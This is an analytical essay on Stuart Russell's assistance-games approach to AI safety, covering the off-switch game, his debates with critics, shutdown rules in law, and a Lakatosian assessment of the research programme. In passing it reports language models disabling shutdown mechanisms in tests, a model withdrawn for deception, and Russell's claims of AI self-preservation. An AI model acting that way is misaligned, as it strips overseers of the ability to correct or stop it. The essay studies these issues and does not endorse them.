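In November 2014 the computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued in *The Myth Of AI* that the fear of machines taking over had become a kind of religion. He said that if somebody learns to print cheap drones that kill people, it makes little difference whether teenagers, terrorists or an algorithm directs them, so society should worry about the drones. Edge, the website that published his piece, collected responses from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, the psychologist Steven Pinker, Russell and others.

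Russell's comparison with the genie comes from this debate. He also wrote that nobody in the field was calling for regulation of basic research, which he considered infeasible and misdirected. Instead, he wanted researchers to change their goal to building intelligence that is "provably aligned with human values." In another contribution to Edge soon afterwards, he suggested giving machines very broad prior beliefs about human values and making them averse to risk, so that they would talk with people at length and study human literature and history before doing anything serious.

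*Human Compatible* brought the argument to general readers. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) valued the book partly as proof that leading scientists now thought AI safety was worth writing books about. Physics Today's *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?* praised it as practical and down-to-earth.

The textbook Russell writes with Peter Norvig, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, probably reached more future researchers. More than 1,500 universities in 135 countries use it, according to NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*. The first three editions taught the standard model, which assumes that a machine knows its objective. The fourth, published in 2020, drops that assumption and covers assistance games. When the Estonian broadcaster ERR asked Russell, in *TI pioneer*, whether he regretted not putting safety at the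 foundation of the book by 2010, he went back further, to 1994.

Russell gave the BBC's Reith Lectures in 2021. The last of the four, broadcast on 22 December, dealt with human control over increasingly capable systems (UKRI, *Reith Lectures explore the impact of AI on our lives*, 2021). By his Senate testimony in July 2023, he was asking for much more than a change in researchers' goals. He wanted the government to license AI providers, create a new agency, and remove systems from the market if they copied themselves or broke into other computers.

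Russell has since become more worried. In the December 2025 interview *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, the interviewer recalled that four years earlier Russell had likened his concern to how he felt about climate change. Russell said the threat now "feels quite a lot closer." In September 2026 he told NDTV that slowing AI development was the wrong way to think about the problem. He wanted a barrier that developers could cross only by demonstrating that a system is safe, as aircraft makers must before their planes carry passengers.

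Russell's early remark about regulation concerned basic research, so it doesn't contradict a rule about releases, but his emphasis has changed. He told the senators that governments could eventually require provably beneficial designs, but that until they exist, only regulation and a culture of safety can prevent serious harm.

### Would anyone build such a machine?

Brooks answered warnings of this kind in *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (Robohub, 2014). He wrote that deep learning gives a machine no intent and no overarching goals, and that a malevolent machine would need both intent and an understanding of human motives. In a 2017 essay, he listed AI with values different from ours among the fears he attributed to mistaken predictions. Boing Boing excerpted the essay in *Distinguished scientist on the mistakes pundits make when they predict the future* (2017).

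MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) replied that Brooks had dispelled common myths about AI but had scarcely engaged with Russell's argument. That seems right, since the argument about the coffee robot doesn't depend on malice. Brooks had a better point about the present, because the robot does need to understand people well enough to foresee that one of them might switch it off, and no machine in 2014 came close to that.

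Russell usually answers questions about timing with a story from physics. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms, and within a day Leo Szilard thought of the neutron chain reaction. The story shows that an eminent scientist can be wrong about what is possible, but it gives no estimate of when anything will happen.

Debating Russell on the Future of Life Institute podcast *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020), Pinker called the disaster scenarios self-refuting. He said they require designers foolish enough to give one vague goal to a machine in control of the whole planet without testing it, and a machine clever enough to cure cancer but too stupid to notice that it shouldn't give people tumors along the way. He pointed out that carmakers don't build cars only to go from A to B as fast as possible, but also add brakes, a steering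 wheel and a muffler.

Russell replied that the number of goals does not matter, because any set of goals ranks possible futures, and the ranking will leave things out. Lists of what people care about omit the color of the sky because nobody is proposing to change it, but many people would be upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes. An optimizer tends to push whatever its designers left out to an extreme, because that frees resources for what they put in.

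This answers the objection about single goals. It doesn't fully answer Pinker's other suggestion, that engineers can build tools for specific problems and never build a general optimizer with power over everything. The program that drained the parks budget could do only limited harm because it controlled only one town's money. Russell replies that companies are investing hundreds of billions of dollars in making AI general.

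LeCun agreed that designers can't predict every effect of an objective, so they must be able to change it when problems appear. He said societies have shaped people and corporations for millennia through laws, contracts and penalties, and that machines should be easier to shape because engineers can modify their objectives directly. He cited Facebook, which had stopped maximizing clicks when the side effects became clear.

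Russell thought the same example supported his side, because Facebook had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people. He added that economists make essentially his point when they discuss externalities, the harms that don't appear in a company's accounts. In his view, fossil-fuel companies are maximizers with a fixed objective, and they outwitted everyone else. Both men used economics, LeCun to argue that people can manage misaligned agents and Russell to argue that they sometimes fail, but neither used the theory of principals and agents.

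Their remaining disagreement is about how much time people would have to correct a mistake. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who tried to summarize the exchange, pointed out that more powerful systems are better at exploiting a flawed objective and each flaw does more harm, so there may be little warning. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy of revising the proxy likewise works only if the machine acts slowly enough and can't block the revision. LeCun largely assumed both conditions.

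Pinker's remedy, testing before release, has a similar gap because tests can miss errors. Russell recalled that Intel tested the arithmetic of its Pentium chip on billions of examples and still missed an error in the circuit. Testing a powerful AI system would be harder than testing arithmetic, which has known right answers, because the test would have to simulate how the world responds to the system.

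### Language models and the missing objective

LeCun raised a more basic objection near the end of the 2019 exchange. Developers train a system in advance to optimize an objective, he wrote, and the system then carries out its task "with no regards to the objective." It cannot find a new strategy for an objective it isn't pursuing. The coffee robot, by contrast, searches for the best plan every time it acts.

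LeCun was right about how such systems work, but he went too far in concluding that they had no way to deviate spontaneously from their original behavior. Since then, language models have disabled shutdown mechanisms in tests. The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* reported that in autumn 2026 OpenAI scrapped the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, because tests showed that it was deceptive and otherwise misaligned. A network that isn't maximizing an explicit objective can still learn behavior that its developers don't want.

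Russell had changed his account by 2023. He told the senators that language models learn to imitate human writing, and that people write with goals such as persuading a reader or finding a spouse. A model may therefore acquire many such goals, and something in a conversation may activate one. He thought this had happened when Microsoft's Bing chatbot, calling itself Sydney, spent pages telling a journalist to leave his wife. He considered this worse than the Midas problem because nobody knows what the objectives are.

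If Russell is right, the danger remains despite the change of technology, but his remedy is hard to apply to language models. In the standard model, a designer writes down an objective, and Russell asks the designer to write down a range of possible objectives instead. The developer of a language model writes down neither. Russell seems to accept this. He told the Senate he saw no obvious way to fix the problems that come from imitating humans, except to drop the idea that language models in their present form are a good route to general AI. He didn't expect companies to drop it, given the billions they were spending.

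In a footnote to the testimony, he described RLHF as a special case of assistance games. In both, a system learns a reward from people, but RLHF doesn't require the model to stay uncertain about that reward. The description therefore gives no reason to expect models trained with RLHF to defer to people.

More recently, Russell told NDTV's *Can AI Destroy Humanity?* that current systems have "a very strong self-preservation instinct" and value their own existence above that of people. In the debate with LeCun, he had argued that a machine needs no such instinct to resist shutdown, because having a task to finish is enough. His older explanation fits the shutdown tests at least as well, since the models in those tests were partway through a series of tasks.

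### The public wording and the theorems

Russell's public statements differ in strength from the results behind them:

| Public claim | What researchers have proved | What the claim leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A robot with a fixed goal will necessarily disable anyone who might switch it off | This holds in the game Russell defined, where pressing the button costs nothing | Resisting may be risky or slow |
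| An optimizer pushes whatever its objective omits to an extreme | Omitted features end at their lowest level if they compete with the listed ones for resources | The loss can be small if the omitted features can't fall far |
| A machine that is uncertain about human preferences will let people switch it off | It never loses by waiting for a rational human who knows everything it knows | People make mistakes, and the machine may have private information, a bad prior or other ways to learn |
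| People can keep power forever over machines more capable than themselves | No theorem about uncertain machines shows this | The off-switch game lasts one round, and the incentive to wait shrinks as the machine learns |

The claims in the first two rows hold up fairly well because their conditions are common. Many jobs last a long time, many resources are scarce, and designers always omit something.

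The third row is a fair reading of the off-switch theorem if it says that an uncertain machine *has a reason* to let people switch it off. Saying that it *will* is a stronger claim, because the machine may have better reasons not to. Russell's 2015 suggestion to make machines risk-averse doesn't justify the stronger claim. When its owner was fallible, the risk-averse robot in the garage switched itself off without asking her anything, which is safe but isn't the long conversation Russell had in mind.

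The word "forever" has the least support. Russell usually presents lasting control as a goal, and in his debate with Pinker he called it "a big ask." He also admitted there that his own proposal could fail, for example if a machine reshaped people's preferences, and that researchers still have many difficult problems to solve. He was more confident in his Senate testimony, which stated that "we will develop forms of AI that are provably safe and beneficial" and called assistance games a general theoretical framework for them. The framework's proofs rest on assumptions about people and machines that nobody has verified for any large model. According to an October 2026 headline in The Information, Russell thinks aligning AI with human goals might be impossible.

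The theorems are also not enough to justify the recommendation to rebuild AI. That requires comparing the cost and reliability of machines that are uncertain about their objectives with those of the alternatives, including simple shutdown modules and agents that rank obedience first. Nobody has made this comparison for systems of commercial size.

### What laws and principles ask for

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit. Once the rules for these systems apply, providers will have to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, notice when they go wrong, guard against relying on them automatically, override their decisions, and halt them with a stop button or something similar.

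Article 14 requires only oversight and a means of stopping the system, although Russell had given the early drafting team extensive analysis. It doesn't regulate what a system maximizes or how certain it is about its goal. A credit-scoring program with one fixed formula can therefore comply if the bank's staff can override and stop it, while a program built on Russell's three principles would not comply if nobody could stop it.

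Other texts also provide for override or shutdown without calling for AI systems to be uncertain about their objectives. Since a 2024 revision, the OECD's AI principles have called for mechanisms to override, repair or safely retire systems that risk causing undue harm. A California bill of the same year, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

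Russell didn't ask Congress to require assistance games either. In his testimony he mentioned them only as a research topic and said the technology was far too undeveloped for a regulator to require. His list of basic safety requirements did include a "termination obligation," which he took from guidelines by the Center for AI and Digital Policy. Providers would have to build in a demonstrably effective way to end a system and all its copies, and use it when they detected something like self-replication.

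Contract theory suggests a further reason for lawmakers to prefer a switch. A regulator, like a court enforcing a contract, can act only on what it can verify. An inspector can press a stop button and see whether the system stops, but has no reliable way to check whether a neural network is uncertain about what people want. Principal-agent economics explains these rules better than the off-switch theorem does, although nothing suggests that their drafters consulted it when writing them.

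However, a system that stops when an inspector presses the button might still avoid being switched off in use, just as some language models did in the shutdown tests. Lawmakers who rely on a switch therefore need one that the system can't tamper with. Russell told ERR that this is technically difficult but necessary, and that it will take a cryptographic shutdown code that a model can't crack, disable, or delete when it copies itself. In the same interview he still recommended machines that are never completely certain of their objective.

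He also wants safety checks built into chips. Anyone can remove the safeguards from a model whose weights are public, and governments can't stop software from spreading, but only a few companies can make advanced chips. In his testimony he proposed computers that won't run a program unless it comes with proof that it is safe. This check would apply equally to machines with fixed and uncertain objectives. He conceded that the change would take a huge effort from governments, industry and users, and suggested that software companies could speed it up by releasing new versions of their products that run only on the safer machines.

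## Judging fruitfulness: is this a progressive line of research?

Assistance games have a famous advocate and many citations, but neither shows that they are good research. The philosopher Imre Lakatos (1970), in *Science as Successful Prediction*, warned that if people could judge a theory only by the "number, faith and vocal energy" of its supporters, truth would lie in power. He proposed judging a whole series of theories by whether it keeps leading to new facts.

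### Lakatos's terms

Karl Popper is commonly credited with the rule that scientists should drop a theory once observations contradict it. Lakatos objected that every theory conflicts with some observations from the day it appears, so scientists who followed the rule would have no theories left. He had earlier used an imaginary planet to illustrate what scientists do instead, in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (Lakatos, 1968).

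An astronomer finds that a planet strays slightly from the path that Newton's laws predict. He keeps the laws, supposes that a second, unseen planet is pulling on the first, and calculates where to look for it. If telescopes find nothing, he supposes that a cloud of cosmic dust is hiding the second planet and sends a satellite to check. If the satellite finds no cloud, he blames its instruments. Newton's laws are the hard core of this research programme, the claims that researchers have agreed not to give up. The assumptions about planets, dust and instruments are the protective belt, which researchers adjust or replace when a prediction fails.

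These adjustments could easily become excuses, so Lakatos asked what each one adds. A series of theories is theoretically progressive if each new one predicts some fact that the one before gave no reason to expect. It is empirically progressive if some of those predictions come true. A series that meets both conditions is progressive, and any other is degenerating. The astronomer meets the first condition, because each guess gives him something new to look for in a particular place. To meet the second, he only has to find something from time to time.

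Someone who sees a white swan and concludes that all swans are white can predict only more white swans, which does not count as a novel prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) adds that a prediction earns credit only if rival theories and common opinion would not have led to it. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to calculate when and where a comet would return, which no rival theory could do. Lakatos's favorite example of a degenerating programme was Marxism, whose followers explained each failed prediction after the event. A degenerating programme can recover, so any judgment applies only to its present condition.

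Good research programmes include a plan, which Lakatos called the positive heuristic, for improving their own models. Newton started with a single point-like planet moving around a fixed sun, which he knew was false. He then let the sun move, added more planets, gave the bodies a size and made them spin. Most of these changes came from the plan, without any conflicting observation to prompt them.

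### A hard core for assistance games

Nobody has officially declared a hard core for this line of research, but three claims are good candidates:

- The machine's payoff is the human's payoff.
- The machine is uncertain what that payoff is.
- What people do is evidence about it.

The best reason for treating these three claims as the hard core is that researchers have kept them while giving up nearly everything else. In the first model, the human acted rationally, knew her own preferences, was the only user and knew everything the robot knew. Later models dropped each of these assumptions. Researchers who gave up one of the three claims usually ended up with a different kind of project. Myers and colleagues, for instance, stopped inferring a reward and trained an assistant to increase the person's influence, and Nayebi made obedience a goal in itself. The three claims also closely match Russell's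 three principles, which supports the choice because Lakatos thought a hard core consisted of what its supporters had decided to defend.

On this definition, the line began nearly a decade before CIRL, among computer scientists studying helpful software, because Fern and colleagues' 2007 assistant already satisfied all three claims. Laidlaw and colleagues credit both Fern's group and CIRL's with introducing assistance games under different names. We could make the line start in 2016 by adding a fourth claim, that the human chooses her actions knowing that the machine is learning from them. But AssistanceZero learned to help a simulated builder whose policy was fixed in advance, so this claim would exclude the largest assistance game solved so far.

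The game with several principals fits less neatly because its humans want different things, so "the human's payoff" has to become the sum of several payoffs. Lakatos allowed researchers to stretch a concept this way if doing so led them to discover something.

The three claims predict nothing by themselves, just as Newton's laws don't predict where a planet will be until someone supplies masses and positions. An assistance game also needs a prior over preferences, a list of possible actions, and an account of how people behave, and these additions are the protective belt.

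### Six shifts, 2016 to 2026

Lakatos's test needs some adjustment for mathematical models. Experiments cannot confirm a theorem, which is certain if its assumptions hold, but they can confirm that real people or machines behave as the model implies. The table therefore separates proofs and simulations from observations of people.

| Shift | What it implied that earlier models did not | Confirmed? | Did it only repair a counterexample? |
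|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy humans (2016–17) | A robot that lacks relevant features will disobey too often | In simulations | No. It dropped the perfectly rational human and added the prediction about features |
| Faster solvers (2018) | A person may do best by pausing, because the pause carries information | In simulations, plus a very preliminary pilot study | No. It removed a computing obstacle |
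| Several principals (2020) | People may act insincerely to sway a shared robot, unless they earn enough by their own work | By proof | No. It extended the model |
| Partial observability (2024) | A loyal assistant should sometimes act without asking, and may ask less when the user knows more | By proof and worked examples | Partly. It produced a counterexample to a broad reading of the off-switch theorem, then stated a narrower result |
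| Large-scale solving (2025) | An assistant can learn to help, and to learn from corrections, with over 10^400 possible goals | With real people, in one building game | No. It answered the objection that such games are too hard to solve |
| Provable learning (2026) | One partner should rarely change its habits while the other adapts quickly | By proof | No. It raised a new question |

The faster solver counts as progress in Lakatos's sense because its solutions contained a behavior nobody had programmed, the informative pause. Handling six recipes instead of two would not have counted on its own.

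The last row refers to a proof by Ananthakrishnan and colleagues that the pair's total shortfall is at most the shortfall of an ideal coordinator plus a term that depends on how often that coordinator changes its plan. As a simplified example, suppose an assistant needs five rounds to adjust each time the human changes her habits. The pair loses 20 rounds if she changes them four times in 1,000 rounds, and 500 if she changes them 100 times. Their algorithm for the human therefore rarely changes policy, and their algorithm for the assistant is designed to adapt when it does. Most people would guess that a steady partner is easier to work with, so the qualitative prediction deserves little credit for novelty. The formula could deserve more if somebody measured real users' losses and found that they followed it.

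### A run of models that each predicted more

The theory has been progressive by Lakatos's definition, because each of its six shifts led to at least one claim that did not follow from earlier models, and none merely explained away a failure. Several of these claims are surprising. For example, few people would expect a perfectly loyal assistant to ask less often because its user had learned something.

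Researchers also seem to have been following a plan. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues covered fallible humans in the off-switch paper itself, one theorem after the rational case, so this extension was not a response to critics. In 2021 Hadfield-Menell told Filan that CIRL was meant to be the simplest base case, and that the game people are really playing with AI has "multiple people, non-stationary rewards, partial information up the wazoo." Fickinger and colleagues had just published on the case of several people. Work on changing preferences and on private information on both sides followed in 2024. Newton's successive models of the planets show the same pattern, in which everyone knows that the current model is false and roughly what will replace it.

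Lakatos asked only for occasional empirical success, and the Minecraft study provides one, since its assistant helped real people. The assistant also learned from corrections. When it had built a wall too high and a person removed one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest. The researchers had not written a rule for that, and an assistant that only predicts the person's next action has no particular reason to do it.

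Most of the new claims are about hypothetical people, which weakens this case. Mathematicians can keep deriving surprising consequences from a set of assumptions whether or not those assumptions are realistic.

### Ten years and one building game

A critic would point first to the third column of the table. After ten years, the only substantial confirmation with people comes from one video game with blocks. The field became famous for predicting that a machine will leave its off switch alone because it is uncertain what people want, but that prediction does not appear to have been tested on any large model.

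The rival approach did better by the same standard. The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to their smaller best-of-n experiments correctly predicted the results of much larger ones. The finding that language models disabled their own shutdown does not favour assistance games in particular, because Omohundro's 2008 argument had already led to that prediction without them. The distinctive contribution of assistance games is the remedy, which the tests did not involve.

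The protective belt may also be too flexible. Filan suggested to Hadfield-Menell that if you can observe only behavior, you can attribute any part of it either to what a person wants or to how she acts on it. Hadfield-Menell agreed, and imagined a pattern of brain activity that reliably predicts what someone does next. The pattern could be the anticipation of ice cream, or it could trigger a tic that she dislikes and can't stop, and observation alone can't distinguish the two. A researcher whose robot fails to help someone can therefore always blame the model of that person's mistakes, so no number of failures would force the researcher to give up the hard core.

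Lakatos rejected changes to a theory that merely redescribe old facts. Russell's remark that RLHF is a special case of assistance games comes close to doing this. It lets supporters credit assistance games with the success of RLHF, although nobody needed assistance games to predict it.

The best reply is one of Lakatos's favorite cases, the chemist William Prout's 1815 claim that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers, taking hydrogen as 1. Chlorine's measured weight was 35.5. Prout's followers blamed impure samples and spent decades improving their methods of purification, but the figure stayed the same. By 1860 the chemist Jean Stas had concluded that the idea had no foundation. The missing step came from another field after 1910, when physicists around Ernest Rutherford worked out that atoms can differ in weight and still behave identically in every chemical reaction.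 Ordinary chlorine is a mixture, with roughly three atoms of weight 35 for every one of weight 37, which averages 35.5.

Something similar may have happened to assistance games. They lacked a believable simulated user, and language models, which other people developed for other reasons, have now provided one. Lakatos noted that setbacks drive most scientists to programmes that offer "cheaper successes," which fairly describes why many alignment researchers moved to RLHF.

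Any stalled project can compare itself to Prout's, but most are never vindicated as his was by Rutherford. Still, the comparison suggests when patience should run out. The lack of computing methods and simulated users explained inaction well in 2018, but explains it much less well in 2026. If someone trains a chat assistant in the way Laidlaw and colleagues sketched, and it serves people better on ambiguous requests than an equally expensive RLHF model, the critics will have been too hasty. If researchers with cheap simulated users try for several more years and fail, or don't try, the label "stagnant" will be hard to dispute.

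### A tool for finding out what cannot work

Both of these arguments depend on treating assistance games as a theory that evidence could support or undermine. Hadfield-Menell described them to Filan as mainly an analytical tool, which lets researchers state assumptions about a person and a machine and work out what follows. If that is right, it makes more sense to judge assistance games by whether they help researchers find mistakes, as people judge double-entry bookkeeping, than by whether they make novel predictions.

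When Filan asked how to think about the equilibria of these games, Hadfield-Menell advised care and said that their main value is in finding the limits of communication. Suppose a person has one of eight equally likely goals and can press a green or a red button once before a robot acts. Even with the best possible code, which assigns four goals to each button, the robot has to guess among four goals and pursues the right one a quarter of the time. Neither better training nor a cleverer robot can improve on this. The designer therefore learns, before building anything, that the robot needs a third button or a chance to ask questions to do better.

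Critics' methods support this view. Carey stated his objection as a CIRL game with a programming error. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* presents an assistance game in which a loyal assistant avoids shutdown. Even Neth, who doubts the whole approach, uses the original model's payoffs to show how a confident assistant stops asking. People who disagree about the conclusions can use the same tool to find each other's errors.

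Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues wrote the off-switch paper partly to convince skeptics in the AI community. When Filan asked whether it had worked, Hadfield-Menell said "Not really." He thought the people they had been arguing with had turned to other concerns. He did think that the paper, and others like it, arguably helped to make AI risk a respectable subject. Lakatos would not have counted this as progress, because it is an effect on opinion.

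Calling something a tool can also be a way to avoid being wrong. Laidlaw and colleagues write that assistance games can be a superior framework for training assistants, and Russell told the Senate that provably beneficial AI will exist. Those are claims about what will work, and the models' usefulness for analysis doesn't make them true. "Tool" best describes how nearly all the researchers used these models until about 2024. AssistanceZero's designers, however, built an assistant and compared it with alternatives that could have outperformed it. It makes sense to judge that work, and anything that follows it, by Lakatos's stricter standard.

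### Kuhn and Laudan

Thomas Kuhn's standards were gentler. In a 1973 lecture, *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, he listed five qualities that scientists look for in a theory: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. To be fruitful, he thought, a theory should reveal new phenomena or previously unnoticed connections between known ones. He added that scientists who share these values can weigh them differently and reasonably disagree.

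Assistance games do well on the second half of Kuhn's definition of fruitfulness, which is revealing new relationships among known phenomena. Before 2016, computer scientists knew that agents with goals resist interference, and decision theorists knew that free information is worth having. The off-switch game connected the two ideas, and CIRL connected the interpretation of behavior with the theory of teaching. Few people have compared the models with data, so there is little evidence that they are accurate. A mathematician who values connections and an engineer who values accuracy could therefore reasonably reach opposite opinions of the same papers.

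In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory from working on it. He thought scientists should accept the approach that has solved the most important problems, but may sensibly pursue a weaker one if it is solving problems faster.

For training assistants, RLHF is clearly the approach to accept, because it works at commercial scale. Which approach to pursue is less clear. Assistance games progressed very quickly, from six recipes in 2018 to more than 10^400 possible houses in 2025. But RLHF went from judging short clips of simulated behavior in 2017 to training the leading chatbots by 2022, so it also progressed faster for most of the decade. Laudan's argument has favored work on assistance games only since 2025, and mostly for problems that RLHF handles badly, such as long tasks with unclear goals.

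Laudan also counted conceptual problems against a theory. Philosophers have raised several about assistance games, including whether people have a single reward function, as the games assume. RLHF makes much the same assumption when it fits one score to people's choices, so this problem doesn't favor either approach.

### Hesse on analogies

Lakatos, Kuhn and Laudan help to judge the models, but the most useful vocabulary for judging the principal-agent analogy comes from the philosopher Mary Hesse's *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963). Her standard example compares gas molecules to billiard balls. Both move and collide, which is the positive analogy. Billiard balls have colors and molecules don't, which is the negative analogy. The neutral analogy consists of the properties of the balls that scientists can't yet confirm or rule out for molecules. Hesse thought these properties make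 a model useful, because each one suggests something to investigate.

Applied to an employee and the robot in CIRL, as matters stood in 2016, her categories come out like this:

| | Properties of employment |
|---|---|
| Positive | One party acts on another's behalf; written instructions leave things out; the measured result is only a stand-in for the aim |
| Negative | The agent dislikes work and risk, needs a wage, may refuse the job, and has aims of its own |
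| Neutral | Whether weaker rewards can be better; whether a willingness to ask for approval reveals good intentions; whether outside norms can fill gaps in the instructions |

The main results of 2016 all come from the negative row, where assistance games depart from principal-agent economics. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the robot the human's payoff, so it had no interests of its own and the remaining problem was about information. All the theorems would fail without this assumption, because a robot with other aims could gain by ignoring the human's answer.

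Hesse also asked whether the properties within each system depend on each other in the same way. The comparison is weakest here. In the shop, a smaller share of sales leads to less effort because work is tiring. CIRL has neither a wage nor effort, so matching "reward function" with "wage formula" doesn't let anyone carry over an economist's conclusion about what happens when the wage changes.

The neutral row is more encouraging. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield took up all three of its questions in 2018, and Hesse thought the purpose of an analogy was to prompt this kind of inquiry. Weakening a machine's reward turned out to make sense only relative to its other rewards, and counting requests for approval turned out to be a poor test. Using norms to fill gaps is still a proposal. The analogy has raised questions that computer scientists were not asking, but so far it has led to few finished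 answers.

A negative analogy can be useful too. A biologist who compares whales with fish and notices that whales have no gills will ask how they breathe. Comparing a robot with an employee might have drawn attention to the robot's lack of desires, but there is no sign in the documentary record that the comparison came first.

In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) draws the same contrast, writing that people bring their own values to a job while an AI system has only the objectives someone programmed into it. He still uses the economists' framework to define the alignment problem, which can arise because the system has the wrong objective, because the people and the system know different things, or because the people it serves disagree. For example, a company could give a system a perfect objective and still have no way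 to check what it does.

LaCroix presents this as a way of organizing existing work, so by Lakatos's standard much of it redescribes that work. But he also proposes a "scaling hypothesis for value-aligned AI", that gaps in information, conflicts of value and imbalances of power systematically grow as systems become more general and spread to more settings and more kinds of people. Researchers could check this by comparing narrow systems with general ones, and if it held up, the economic framework would have led to a successful prediction.

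His contrast between people and machines may not last, because it fits a planner better than a trained network. "Has aims of its own" clearly belonged in the negative row for the robot of 2016, but for a large language model in 2026 it belongs in the neutral row, along with all the economic results that depend on a conflict of interest. The part of the analogy that the Berkeley group discarded could turn out to be the most useful.

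### What would show where the credit belongs

If assistance games succeed one day, inverse reinforcement learning, decision theory and game theory could each deserve some of the credit, alongside principal-agent economics. To divide that credit, we would need observations that fit one source better than the others.

In the off-switch game, a robot waits for a human's approval for the same reason it would wait for a reading from an accurate ice sensor. That result belongs to decision theory, so it can't help economics.

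*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* helps to separate the assistance game from plain inverse reinforcement learning. When one action suits two goals, a robot that assumes it is being ignored can raise its confidence in the right goal only up to a ceiling. If the person wants goal A, with a prior probability of b, the ceiling is

m·b / (m·b + k·(1 − b)),

where k is the number of equally good actions for someone who wants A, and m the number for someone who wants B. In the block-building example, b is 0.3, k is 1 and m is 2, so the robot never gets above 0.46 and always builds B. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* proves that assuming a more rational human doesn't lift the ceiling. A robot that expects to be taught has no such limit.

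Whether the robot that expects teaching does better in practice depends on what people do. Let q be the chance that a person who wants B makes her goal clear by putting her block on top. This robot is right whenever she wants A, and right with probability q when she wants B, so its success rate is 0.3 + 0.7q. The other robot is right exactly when she wants B, so its success rate is 0.7.

| How often people who want B make it clear | Robot that expects teaching | Robot that assumes it is ignored |
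|---|---|---|
| 50% (they pay no attention to the robot) | 65% | 70% |
| 57% | 70% | 70% |
| 80% | 86% | 70% |
| 100% | 100% | 70% |

An experimenter could measure q in an afternoon with some wooden blocks. If q is well above 57 percent, treating the human as a second player adds something that inverse reinforcement learning alone doesn't. But the credit would go to game theory and research on teaching, and principal-agent economics would still have contributed only the names of the players.

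For economics to earn credit, its distinctive assumption, the conflict of interest, has to matter. Crawford and Sobel's model of the department head offers a sharp test. With the right budget equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, their theory gives the largest number of distinct grades of advice that the director can believe:

| Extra that the adviser wants | Grades of advice |
|---|---|
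| 0.02 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 1 (the advice is worthless) |

Researchers could train one language model as an adviser with a known bias and another as the director, then compare the number of grades of advice they settle on with the number the economics predicts. Neither inverse reinforcement learning nor the theorem on free information yields that prediction. Agreement would show that the economics describes trained models, but the result would be fruitful only if somebody then used it, for example to estimate a model's unknown bias from how vague its advice is.

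Research that didn't use the analogy offers a rough comparison. Fern and colleagues used no economic analogy when they built an assistant that was uncertain about its user's goal, and the experimenters who measured overoptimization started from Goodhart's law. Their success shows that researchers could reach those results without the analogy, though it may still have helped others. The most persuasive evidence for the analogy would be a result that researchers couldn't reach, or at least didn't reach, without it.

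Holmström and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus, b = p₁ − k·p₂, could provide a case where economics was both the source of an idea and fruitful. Here p₁ and p₂ are the values of the measured and unmeasured qualities, and k is how strongly they compete. Suppose a developer can measure perfectly whether a model's code passes its tests, but has no measure of whether people can read it. The usual advice is to improve the measurement, but the test measurement is already perfect. The formula implies that the developer should still weaken the reward for passing tests, and weaken it further the more the two qualities compete. If a team took that rule from the economists and got better code than teams who kept improving their tests, its documents would show where the idea came from and its results would show that the idea helped.
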